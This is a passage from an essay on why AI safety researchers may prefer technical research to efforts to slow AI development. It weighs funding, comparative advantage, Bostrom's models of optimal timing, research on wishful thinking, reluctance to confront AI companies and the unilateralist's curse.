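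Pay could in principle help measure how much people like a kind of work. People will accept less money for work they love, so employers can offer less. Technical safety jobs often pay more than the alternatives, but AI companies want the same skills and push up salaries, so the higher pay does not show that people dislike the work. A better measure would be how much salary a person with several offers would give up to do the research she likes best.

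The simplest rival explanation is comparative advantage, the idea that people should do what they are good at relative to others. Suppose a researcher could produce ten units of technical work or four of policy work, and a lawyer could produce one unit of technical work or five of policy work. Together they produce ten units of technical work and five of policy work if each does what they are best at, but only one and four if they swap. The researcher is nearly as good at policy as the lawyer, but she should still do technical work unless a unit of policy work is worth more than two and a half units of technical work.

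The appeal of technical work may influence people before they consider AI safety. A researcher might be productive at technical work because she has studied machine learning since she was nineteen, and she studied it because she loved it. Choosing technical safety work at twenty-five could be entirely reasonable given her skills, but she began building those skills before she had heard of AI risk. Because of this selection effect, a field that recruits mainly from computer science departments will have a large technical majority even if nobody in it reasons badly.

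Comparative advantage can also favour policy work. Governance organisations want people who understand both machine learning and policy, and such people are scarce. A researcher who compares herself with the average lawyer may conclude that she has nothing to offer on policy, although many policy teams already have lawyers and lack someone who knows how a model is trained. She does not know her comparative advantage unless she has looked at what those teams need.

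### Who pays for the work

Researchers also go where there is money, and in AI safety much of it comes from one funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists donations totaling about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million, or 72%. The total counts some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another. For 2026 the bulletin forecasts about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient's share falling to just over half.

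Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These figures do not show how much went to technical research alone, because fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field and training them, can serve policy as well as technical work. Manifund does not divide its totals between technical and other work either.

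Coefficient Giving also sought applications for work on policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis through its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline. Grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year. Some other funding supports restraint more directly. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists efforts to restrict AI among his priorities, including speed limits, veto committees and off-switches. Tallinn was to provide $34 million of the about $63 million in grants that the fund recommended in its main 2026 round, though his priorities also include constructive uses of AI.

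Someone who wanted to work on restraining AI development would have had less trouble finding funding in 2026 than a few years earlier. If researchers had always chosen their work based on the available funding, we could learn little about their tastes from those choices.

This explanation leaves open why funders would favour technical research. They might think it is more valuable, it might produce papers they can judge, or more good researchers might apply to do it. Grantmakers don't solve the technical puzzles themselves, so the enjoyment of solving them should influence them less than it influences researchers. They may still admire people who solve them, and they can only choose among the proposals they receive. If most talented applicants want to do interpretability, even a funder with no preference will fund a lot of it.

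A public record of rejected proposals would help show whether the lean towards technical work comes from funders or applicants. If funders turned down strong proposals on slowing AI in favour of weaker technical ones, that would suggest they prefer technical work. If they received hardly any proposals on slowing AI, the lean would come from the applicants.

### Easy problems and central problems

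Preferences could also affect which technical problems people choose. In 2024 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, claimed that researchers in the field pick tractable problems over central ones.

Oppenheimer noticed something similar in the work on the hydrogen bomb. In Polenberg's transcript, he describes a tendency, "in this job, as in many others", to solve the easy problems and leave the really tough ones alone. He thought his own committee had resisted it because it kept returning to the toughest question.

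This tendency and fascination with minds should lead people to different problems, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone fascinated by minds would want to know what a goal is or what makes a system an agent, which are among the hardest questions in the field, while someone who likes solving puzzles would choose questions she can answer with an experiment. If Wentworth is right about what researchers do, that is some evidence against the idea that a love of deep problems drives them.

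The staffing figures look more like the second pattern. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only about eight people currently working in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, and about 120 in interpretability. These counts are crude because each organisation is assigned to a single category, so all the safety researchers counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability. Interpretability may also appeal to both tastes, since it lets people look inside something like a mind and get results within months.

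Choosing a tractable problem is often the right decision. Suppose a researcher can work on either a central problem, with a 1 in 500 chance of a solution worth 100 units, or an easier problem, with a 1 in 2 chance of a solution worth one unit. The expected value is 0.2 units for the central problem and 0.5 for the easier one, so she should choose the easier one.

But this assumes that the easier result is useful on its own. Suppose instead that it helps only if somebody eventually solves the central problem, and the chance of that is 10%. The expected value of the easier problem falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which makes the central problem four times as valuable as the easier one. The researcher's skills and chances of success haven't changed, so her decision depends on whether partial progress is worth anything without the rest.

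People who disagree about whether work on today's models will help make later ones safer will also disagree about Wentworth's complaint. A researcher may believe that a tool for detecting deception in today's models will make the next models safer even if nobody produces a complete theory of alignment. If she is right, working on the tool is a sensible use of her time. Someone who thinks that today's models tell us little about much more powerful ones will see the same project as a distraction, and neither of them has to be biased.

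Career pressure can produce the same pattern even among people who agree with Wentworth. A doctoral student has a few years to publish something. If she spends them on a central problem and gets nowhere, she may not get another job, although the field would benefit if some students took that risk. So she may choose an easier problem while knowing the central one matters more, just as some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos although they thought the project should have ended.

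Researchers who chose easier problems because they liked them would be likely to exaggerate how much those problems matter, while those who chose them for their careers would have less need to. One could therefore ask researchers separately which problems they consider most important and which they work on, and see how often the answers match. A perfect match would be a little suspicious, because skills, funding and the need for a job should lead at least some people to work on problems they don't consider the most important.

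### The biologists who called for a halt

People can also turn against a project that once attracted them. Mirror life would consist of organisms made from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary living things use. Building a mirror cell is an appealing scientific problem, partly because no such life has ever existed. In 2024 a group of biologists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life themselves, called for a halt to such work because they feared that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

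These biologists stopped despite the appeal of the problem, so appeal does not always decide what scientists do. They also warned of the danger before anyone had made a mirror organism, whereas Oppenheimer thought scientists argued about what to do with their work only after it had succeeded technically.

This is a single case, and conditions were favourable because the biologists could move to neighbouring research, as Rotblat did, and no large industry was selling mirror organisms. Those who signed the call are also the ones it persuaded, so their example is little evidence of how strongly the work attracted everyone else.

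The biologists who had worked on mirror life were offering to give up their own project, but most AI safety researchers who called for a halt to AI development would be asking other people to give up theirs. They could continue their own research in the meantime. If they loved only the safety research, they would lose little from a slowdown and gain more time for that research. Fascination explains their reluctance best if they mainly want to see the minds built.

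## Does the hope of living to see the benefits affect views on speed?

People may also want advanced AI soon because they hope it will save their lives. If safe AI could cure ageing and most diseases, anyone who died a few years before it arrived would miss centuries of healthy life. Grace wrote that a short delay is fine for posterity, but could mean her own generation dying "on the cusp of a utopian eternity".

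Someone who believes in this future might accept that a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe and still oppose it because she might die before the benefits arrive. That would be a preference rather than a bias. Her reasoning is motivated only if her hope makes her underestimate the danger or how much a delay would reduce it.

### Bostrom on speed and safety

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much it matters if humanity is slow to develop advanced technology, and argued that the answer depends on whose lives count. He concluded that total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, including that of people who don't exist yet, should choose safety over speed. For them, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delay would use up very little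 of that time.

Bostrom reached a different answer for utilitarians with a "person-affecting" view, who care about people who exist or will exist but do not count it as a loss if possible people never come into being. For them, extinction would still be a disaster, but so would letting everyone now alive die of old age just before a cure is found, and they have to balance the two dangers. Bostrom thought this mattered even for sceptics, since it would be overconfident to put the chance of such breakthroughs in our time below about 1%.

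A researcher who says she works on AI risk for the sake of future generations can't easily object to a ten-year pause by saying that people would die waiting. She may care about both future generations and people alive today, as most people do, but then she should be willing to say how much weight she gives each.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which considers the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it still raises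 life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%. The table applies his formula to a starting risk of 20%, first with his death rate and then with a lower one.

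| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

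The second column of waits uses a lower death rate because 2.5% a year is too high for the next few years. Most deaths come late in life, whereas the 2.5% rate assumes that people with 40 years left are equally likely to die in each of them. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of eight billion. That lower rate is too low for a long delay, since the people alive today will grow older. The best wait in the 10% row is therefore between eight months and eleven years, and a model that treats death as equally likely at every age can't narrow that range.

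Bostrom also tried many refinements. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, as does reluctance to gamble with the life one already has. Expecting life to be much better after the launch favours an earlier one. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study a system that is nearly ready to deploy, so he suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then being prepared to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before using it fully.

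Bostrom listed more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### The break-even point for one person

The trade-off is simpler for somebody who cares only about whether she personally reaches the good outcome. Let p be the probability that launching AI today causes a catastrophe, and m the probability that she dies of something else in the coming year. If the launch happens today, she reaches the good outcome with probability 1 − p. If it happens in a year, by which time the risk has fallen to q, she reaches it with probability (1 − m)(1 − q). Waiting is better for her if

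(1 − m)(1 − q) > 1 − p

which is the same as

p − q > (1 − p)m / (1 − m).

With p = 20% and m = 1%, the right-hand side is 0.8 percentage points, so she should want the delay if it brings the risk of catastrophe below 19.2%.

| Her risk of dying this year | Fall in risk needed if p = 20% | Fall in risk needed if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy person in her early twenties) | 0.06 points | 0.04 points |
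| 1% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |

The more dangerous AI is, the smaller the improvement she needs, because she has less to lose by dying before it arrives.

The calculation assumes that a successful launch would save her immediately and that dying in a catastrophe is no worse for her than dying of natural causes. It assigns no value to the extra year of ordinary life or to anyone else's survival. If she would enjoy that year, or has grandchildren whose survival matters to her, she should be more willing to wait. The calculation also assumes that nobody else launches in the meantime. If a careless developer might launch first, q could be higher than p, and the delay would harm her.

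A healthy 25-year-old researcher who puts the risk at 20% should therefore welcome a year's delay even if it lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Her wish to live gives her almost no reason to oppose a pause of a few years, but a strong reason to oppose a sixty-year ban and perhaps to worry that a short pause would turn into one. She may also be thinking of her parents, who have fewer years left to see the benefits.

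*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the dangers of waiting. It found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than is good for humanity. Binder drew the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk, presumably because such people would use the extra safety to launch sooner.

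### Objections to Bostrom's case

Most of Bostrom's critics objected to what he chose to count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want things that a sum of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival. Another commenter compared the person-affecting view to that of someone willing to kill anyone who gets in the way of his goal. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally.

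The comparison with a killer is unfair to people who sincerely hold the view, because the view counts the lives of everyone alive today, not just their own. But Kulveit's objection is hard to answer. If living people care about what happens after their deaths, a calculation made on their behalf should include that concern.

A third commenter argued that Bostrom had overlooked outcomes worse than death, such as a few people controlling AI and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. Such outcomes would also affect the break-even calculation, which treats every failure as no worse than dying.

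In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom doubted that most people would accept anything like Bostrom's bargain. He expected most to refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and to think the question absurd. He argued that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticised Bostrom for not discussing consent. A defender of speed could answer that the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to that either. Still, we usually expect someone who creates a new danger to seek more permission than someone who leaves an old one in place.

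Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote this, so he had more to lose from a delay than most doctoral students. He was opposed anyway, so his interest in living longer did not decide his view.

### Wishful predictions in the laboratory

The discussion so far has treated this hope as a preference. Whether it also distorts beliefs is partly a psychological question. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed research on whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it more. It found the evidence "surprisingly thin", with mixed results from studies that tested the idea directly.

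People tend to predict what they want. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. In later elections the correlation between preference and prediction ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. But this correlation doesn't show that the wish caused the prediction. Voters may have liked a candidate because he seemed likely to win, or the same news may have made him seem both better and more likely to win. Only an experiment that changes what people want can separate these explanations.

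Krizan and Windschitl accepted Kunda's general argument for motivated reasoning, but they suspected that predictions might be less vulnerable to it. Someone who predicts tomorrow's stock prices knows she will soon find out whether she was right, and she may keep her hopes down to avoid disappointment. Someone who predicts that AI will cure ageing by 2060 has much less reason to be this cautious, because she won't find out for decades.

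Later experiments have strengthened the case that people's desires bias their predictions. *Not by desire alone* cites a 2013 experiment in which Windschitl and three colleagues randomly assigned which outcome people would want, and still found the bias. It also cites a study by Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in which the bias persisted even though participants could earn up to $50 for accuracy. However, *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports experiments that looked for a motivational cause of people's belief that bad events are more likely to happen to others than to themselves, and found none.

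That work also describes an older experiment with the opposite result. Participants thought a farmer's daughter picking an apple at random was more likely to get a bad one if the bad apples were fatally poisonous than if they were sour. If people sometimes judge an outcome more likely because it is terrible, a researcher's dread of extinction could raise her estimate of the risk, while her hope of a cure could lower it.

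The experiments also leave out cases where people can influence the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl excluded these because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so is more likely to win. Safety researchers have a small influence on whether alignment is solved, so some of their optimism could be a reasonable forecast of what their own efforts will achieve.

### Do forecasters expect AI just in time?

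Forecasts of when AI will arrive offer a more direct test. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the writer Kevin Kelly proposed what he called the Maes-Garreau law, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them. In a stronger version, people expect AI to arrive shortly before they die.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger version on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection going back to the 1950s. They found no evidence for it. Experts and non-experts both most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

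AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that in the same body of predictions, there was almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If people placed AI just before their own deaths, older forecasters would expect a much shorter wait. For example, a 40-year-old who hoped to live to 80 would predict AI in nearly 40 years, and a 70-year-old with the same hope would predict it in about ten.

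Kelly's weaker version is harder to rule out. Almost anyone under 60 can expect to live another 20 years, so most forecasters who predict 20 years could fit the law without thinking about their own deaths. Perhaps they choose 20 years because it is near enough to be interesting and too far away for anyone to check.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. But a difference between AI researchers and other people would not show wishful thinking. People who expect AI soon have more reason to enter the field, so researchers would predict earlier dates than outsiders even if hope affected nobody's judgement.

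These tests concern when AI will arrive, but the argument about slowing down depends more on how much safer a delay would make it. The break-even calculation shows that even a small bias in estimating this could change someone's conclusion. For someone with a 1% yearly risk of death who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points, but not if it lowers it by 0.7. Nobody can measure the effect of a year's safety research that precisely, so a person who hoped for an early launch could settle on the lower figure and no evidence would contradict her.

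Haggstrom makes an accusation of this kind against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in a 2024 essay imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Haggstrom thinks Amodei is intelligent enough to see the flaws in Bostrom's argument but susceptible to motivated reasoning because he strongly wants to press ahead. Haggstrom attributes that desire mainly to glory and ambition, however, rather than a wish to live longer. He bases the charge largely on the heroic tone of a later essay by Amodei and its brief dismissal of the theoretical case for catastrophe, which is thin evidence about anyone's motives. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress.

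### Cures without superintelligence

Grace questioned whether people have to choose between slower AI and longer lives. She thought narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, could plausibly already help a lot with medicine and longevity. Research on ageing might even move faster, in her view, if companies put more effort into medical systems and less into general-purpose agents. She noted that others disagreed.

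Her reply works only if a slowdown is selective. A general fall in AI funding, which she also counted as slowing down, would probably hold back the medical systems too. Bostrom is less hopeful about the timing, since new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But he agrees that a longer wait would be less deadly if she were right. If everyone became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now, and most people alive today could still expect to see it.

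Smaller gains would matter too. If better medicine halved a person's yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify a year's delay would also halve, from 0.8 to 0.4 percentage points.

One of Bostrom's commenters proposed cryonics as a way to pursue a longer life without endangering everyone else. Cryonics preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up. This suggests that most people don't want a very long life enough to accept much cost or strangeness for it, although AI safety researchers may be different.

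Someone who opposes slowing down AI because she hopes it will help her live longer should be pleased to hear that medicine might advance without superintelligence. She might look into the idea and conclude that it won't work. But if she dismisses it without much interest, the hope of a longer life is probably not her main reason for wanting AI soon.

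## Why do people who fear AI hesitate to oppose those who build it?

A researcher who expects no personal benefit from advanced AI may still dislike the idea of quarreling with the people who build it. Grace listed this discomfort among the motives. Technical safety research seldom requires such conflict, and the large AI companies have their own safety teams. Conflict is nearly always necessary in adversarial advocacy, meaning public or political effort to restrain a project that its builders want to continue.

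### lc's "weird resistance"

In the April 2022 post that Grace credits, lc compared AI to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel has missile defences, but it also works to delay the programme by pressing its allies for sanctions, sabotaging facilities and trying to persuade nuclear scientists to defect. An Israeli strategist who expected Iran to get the bomb eventually would still want to delay it, because every year without one is worth having. lc thought that people who expected AI to kill everyone should reason in the same way and try to talk AI researchers into stopping, and was surprised to find that this idea was "quasi-taboo".

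lc had already tried it on EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that was building and releasing large language models. Many of its members knew the arguments about AI risk and agreed with them. lc joined their online chat, told them they seemed to be hastening everyone's death, and argued politely with a few of them for about an hour. Some admitted that publishing one of their technical results had been a mistake, and that they perhaps enjoyed publishing impressive work too much. The group later did more alignment research, but it had hinted at such plans before, and lc did not know whether the conversation had helped.

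Readers objected to the word "taboo". One had discussed the idea with various people for five years and pointed out that people can disagree with a proposal without forbidding it. Another said that thinking about it brought on a wordless inhibition, like being about to ask a stranger a silly question. A third felt no such inhibition. lc then withdrew the word, saying only that the idea had met "a lot of weird resistance". Grace's essay still cites lc for the near-taboo, so that part of her case is weaker than it seems.

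One commenter had argued for years against antagonising the AI industry. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuel emissions even though climate scientists agree about the danger, and they would struggle far more if the only recognised experts were petroleum engineers. The commenter thought AI was in that position, and so wanted to win over the industry's experts before calling for bans. The commenter changed their mind because the expected arrival of human-level AI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, and because it no longer seemed safe to assume that a ban would get easier as the danger came closer. Since the new forecast helped change the commenter's position, that position was probably not just an excuse for avoiding conflict.

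### Alexander's case for the alliance

In August 2022 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community". Its members would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. People worried about AI had helped found both companies, and safety researchers who left OpenAI had founded Anthropic.

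Readers often asked him why the safety movement did not turn on these companies. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, but people could glare a little at a friend who took a capabilities job, or campaign for burdensome regulation. Alexander gave several reasons for keeping the peace:

- The companies fund their safety teams well and give them access to the latest models.
- Safety research needs recruits, and most potential recruits are students and academics who like AI research. They might come to see safety people as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.
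- Friendly companies might agree to stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and might help to draft regulation.

He also expected a shaming campaign to hurt the companies capable of shame most, which is part of the race argument. He called the case for betraying the companies "pretty slim".

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, thought regulation to slow AI research would fail because nearly everyone likes new technology and the jobs it brings. He also thought the attempt would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

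These are predictions about other people's behaviour, and they may be correct. But Alexander lists the benefits of the alliance without subtracting the harm it helps the companies do. Suppose a company's safety team lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point while its capabilities research raises it by three. Even if every benefit on the list were real, people who fear AI would have reason to regret helping the company grow. Alexander acknowledged this problem, remarking that safety people kept creating AI companies and leading investment in them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, later used the same comparison as a criticism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes him as saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

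Alexander objected to making enemies, not to restraint itself. He imagined a coalition with trade unions and civil libertarians, and rules that would let only three big companies research human-level AI, and only slowly. He thought the companies would be delighted with such rules. His objection therefore applies much less to measures the companies could accept.

### Defection and punishment

Alexander framed the choice as between cooperating and defecting, which in ordinary speech means betrayal. The terms come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each can gain at the other's expense by defecting.

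Grace thought the word was wrong here. She argued that a push for caution also serves AI researchers' interests, since they presumably don't want to destroy the world and many agree that AI might do so. They also have no right to endanger everyone, so asking them to be careful doesn't violate their rights. She found the supposed cooperation one-sided, since safety people were afraid even to say what they wanted, while capabilities people kept building.

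She argued that people who really fear retaliation should say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect". The distinction matters because researchers who dread an argument with a friend would rather think of themselves as loyal than as afraid. If they see their motive as fear, they can ask how likely retaliation is and how much it would hurt them, which they are unlikely to do if they believe they have a duty of loyalty.

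Grace added that talk of betrayal can itself do damage. Someone who described every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner" would eventually hurt the partner, even if the evenings were innocent.

Byrnes may still be right, because AI researchers who feel attacked may stop listening even if they have no right to feel that way. Grace also conceded that things would be more complicated if the builders were confident that their AI was safe and she merely disagreed. Some builders are confident, including Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whom Alexander cites as saying that AI will be fine and that warning people about existential risk is irresponsible. So Zuckerberg would not regard a campaign for caution as cooperation.

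Her last argument was that even if the safety community had to stay on good terms with AI companies, most people are outside that community and have as much at stake. She called it a huge oversight to give up on slowing AI because one group is badly placed to attempt it. This is a good answer to Alexander wherever outsiders are willing to act. But they would need to know what to ask for, and safety researchers, who are best able to tell them, might then be blamed by the companies. Briefing a politician's staff would presumably anger the companies less than leading a rally.

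### Harm by action and harm by silence

Some of the reluctance may come from a general tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful acts. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, who is about to play a much better tennis player in a final and knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it unprompted and John keeps quiet. In both versions, John wants his opponent to fall ill, and the opponent gets a stomach ache. Sixty-five per cent of the students judged the silence less immoral than the recommendation, and only one student judged it worse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, 68% judged saying nothing less immoral.

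Critics suspected that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction only when they compare the two side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore showed each of 313 online participants only one version of each story. Those who read the action version still judged more harshly, by a little under half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the action version would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the inaction version about 63% of the time.

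A safety researcher whose campaign backfired would have caused harm by acting, whereas if she stays silent and AI causes a catastrophe, she has only failed to prevent it, and the companies are the obvious culprits. Students who excused John's silence usually reasoned this way. Of the 26 such students who gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that he had played a smaller part in the outcome by keeping quiet. This distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it may also be a case of motivated reasoning. Spranca and colleagues suggested that it may be self-serving, because people who feel responsible only for the harm they cause need not worry about the harm they could prevent.

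The effect is much weaker when people know the risks. In another of their experiments, 48 participants compared an infection that had a 20% chance of causing brain damage with a treatment that had a 15% chance. They preferred the more dangerous option of doing nothing in 19 of 144 comparisons, or 13%. When the experimenters swapped the risks, participants preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 3 of 144. Nobody can tell a safety researcher whether a campaign would raise or lower the risk from AI, so the habit could influence her more.

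The habit can't explain everything Grace noticed. Technical safety research is also an action, and it does harm if it helps make AI more powerful, yet researchers take it up gladly. A full explanation has to distinguish campaigns from research, and one obvious difference is that campaigns upset people.

### Telling people what they don't want to hear

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the name in 1970, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other reasons for silence, such as an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

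Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend asked whether they knew it. The friend needed 75% to graduate on time. Among the 309 students he analysed, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Reluctance was closely related to fear of upsetting the friend, and only slightly to fear of blame.

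These were imagined reactions, but an older field experiment found something similar in real behaviour. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, experimenters "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, finders returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news, except in Madrid. The finders did not know the recipients, so they were not protecting a friendship.

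Someone who tells an AI researcher that his work may help to kill everyone is accusing him as well as giving him bad news. The imaginary friend in Dibble's study had failed through his own efforts, and Dibble thought this was why students worried so little about being blamed. Somebody who criticises a friend's job has much better reason to expect anger, so she could well be more reluctant to speak. But a researcher can work for regulation without confronting her friend, although he may read about it.

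If Dibble is right, people often keep quiet out of kindness, which can distort judgement as easily as fear can. A researcher who can't bear to hurt her friend has a motive to believe that his company is safe, because then she would have nothing hurtful to tell him.

lc's hour with EleutherAI went better than these experiments might lead one to expect, perhaps because its members already accepted that AI was dangerous. A commenter warned that the same approach would go badly at DeepMind, where fewer people did.

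### The typical activist

Researchers may also not want to be the kind of person who campaigns. The psychologist Nadia Bashir and her colleagues found that Americans and Canadians tended to picture feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric, and that this made the activists less persuasive.

In an experiment described in the University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013), 89 students read a profile of a journalist and then an article about women's rights under her name. The profile either described her as a "typical" feminist, described her as an atypical one, or did not mention feminism. Students who read the typical feminist's article were less inclined to act for women's rights. The team found much the same with an environmentalist and 140 Americans recruited online. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, explains that the typical feminist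 went to rallies, while the atypical one raised money at social events. In the environmental study, readers were put off partly because they did not want to associate with such a person.

Safety researchers may share this distaste, and it could keep them out of a cause they agree with. But the experiments also give them a defensible reason to avoid rallies, since a rally may put off the people it is meant to persuade.

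These experiments are weaker support for saying nothing. Everyone in them read an article in favour of the cause, so the results compare one kind of advocate with another and can't show that a militant advocate does worse than no advocate. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, immediately after reading, and nobody measured whether a scientist who takes a political position loses credibility as an expert. Later work by Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel found that stereotypes of activists vary and that some are positive. A researcher who accepted these findings would think carefully about how to campaign, but could still decide to do it.

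### The unilateralist's curse

Some reasons for restraint have nothing to do with embarrassment or friendship. Suppose ten people want to reduce the risk from AI, and any of them could launch a public campaign that the others could not undo. The campaign would in fact do harm. Each person judges it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one of them launches it is

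1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

If ten developers independently decide whether to launch a project that would be harmful, and each judges correctly nine times out of ten, at least one will probably launch it, because the most optimistic developer can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If the ten launched only when a majority voted to, the chance of a harmful launch would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

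Someone who finds that she alone favours a campaign should doubt her judgement. Suppose that campaigns are as likely to be good as bad, and that each person independently approves of 60% of good campaigns and 10% of bad ones. Her own approval makes the odds six to one that this campaign is good. If she then learns that nine others considered it and thought it harmful, each of their verdicts multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.9, which brings them to nearly 250 to one against.

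Those nine verdicts count only if the people behind them thought about the question. If they never considered the campaign, she learns nothing from their inaction, and the odds are still six to one in favour. If they all took their opinion from the same blog post, they should count for little more than one person. If Grace was right that few people had seriously considered slowing down AI, the reluctance to try it was poor evidence against it.

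The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block a campaign. If the ten people campaign only when nobody objects, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good campaign, they will block a good campaign 65% of the time. A community in which one worried colleague can stop a plan makes as many mistakes as one in which a single enthusiast can start it, though its mistakes are harder to see.

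AI development may be a better example of the unilateralist's curse than a campaign is. Few campaigners can change public opinion alone, and others can usually answer them. But if ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly believing it safe, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them built it.

The natural remedy is to consult other people before acting. One commenter on lc's post had come to support asking AI researchers to stop but, citing the unilateralist's curse, wanted a well-coordinated group to do it after a lot of planning. People who share that concern should want more discussion of slowing down AI, because they can't learn what their colleagues think of a plan unless someone brings it up.

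### Costs to colleagues

Another reason for restraint is consideration for others who work on AI safety, because campaigners can damage the reputation they share. A safety researcher inside a company may need her colleagues' trust to get a release delayed, and she could lose it if outsiders who also speak for "AI safety" call those colleagues murderers.

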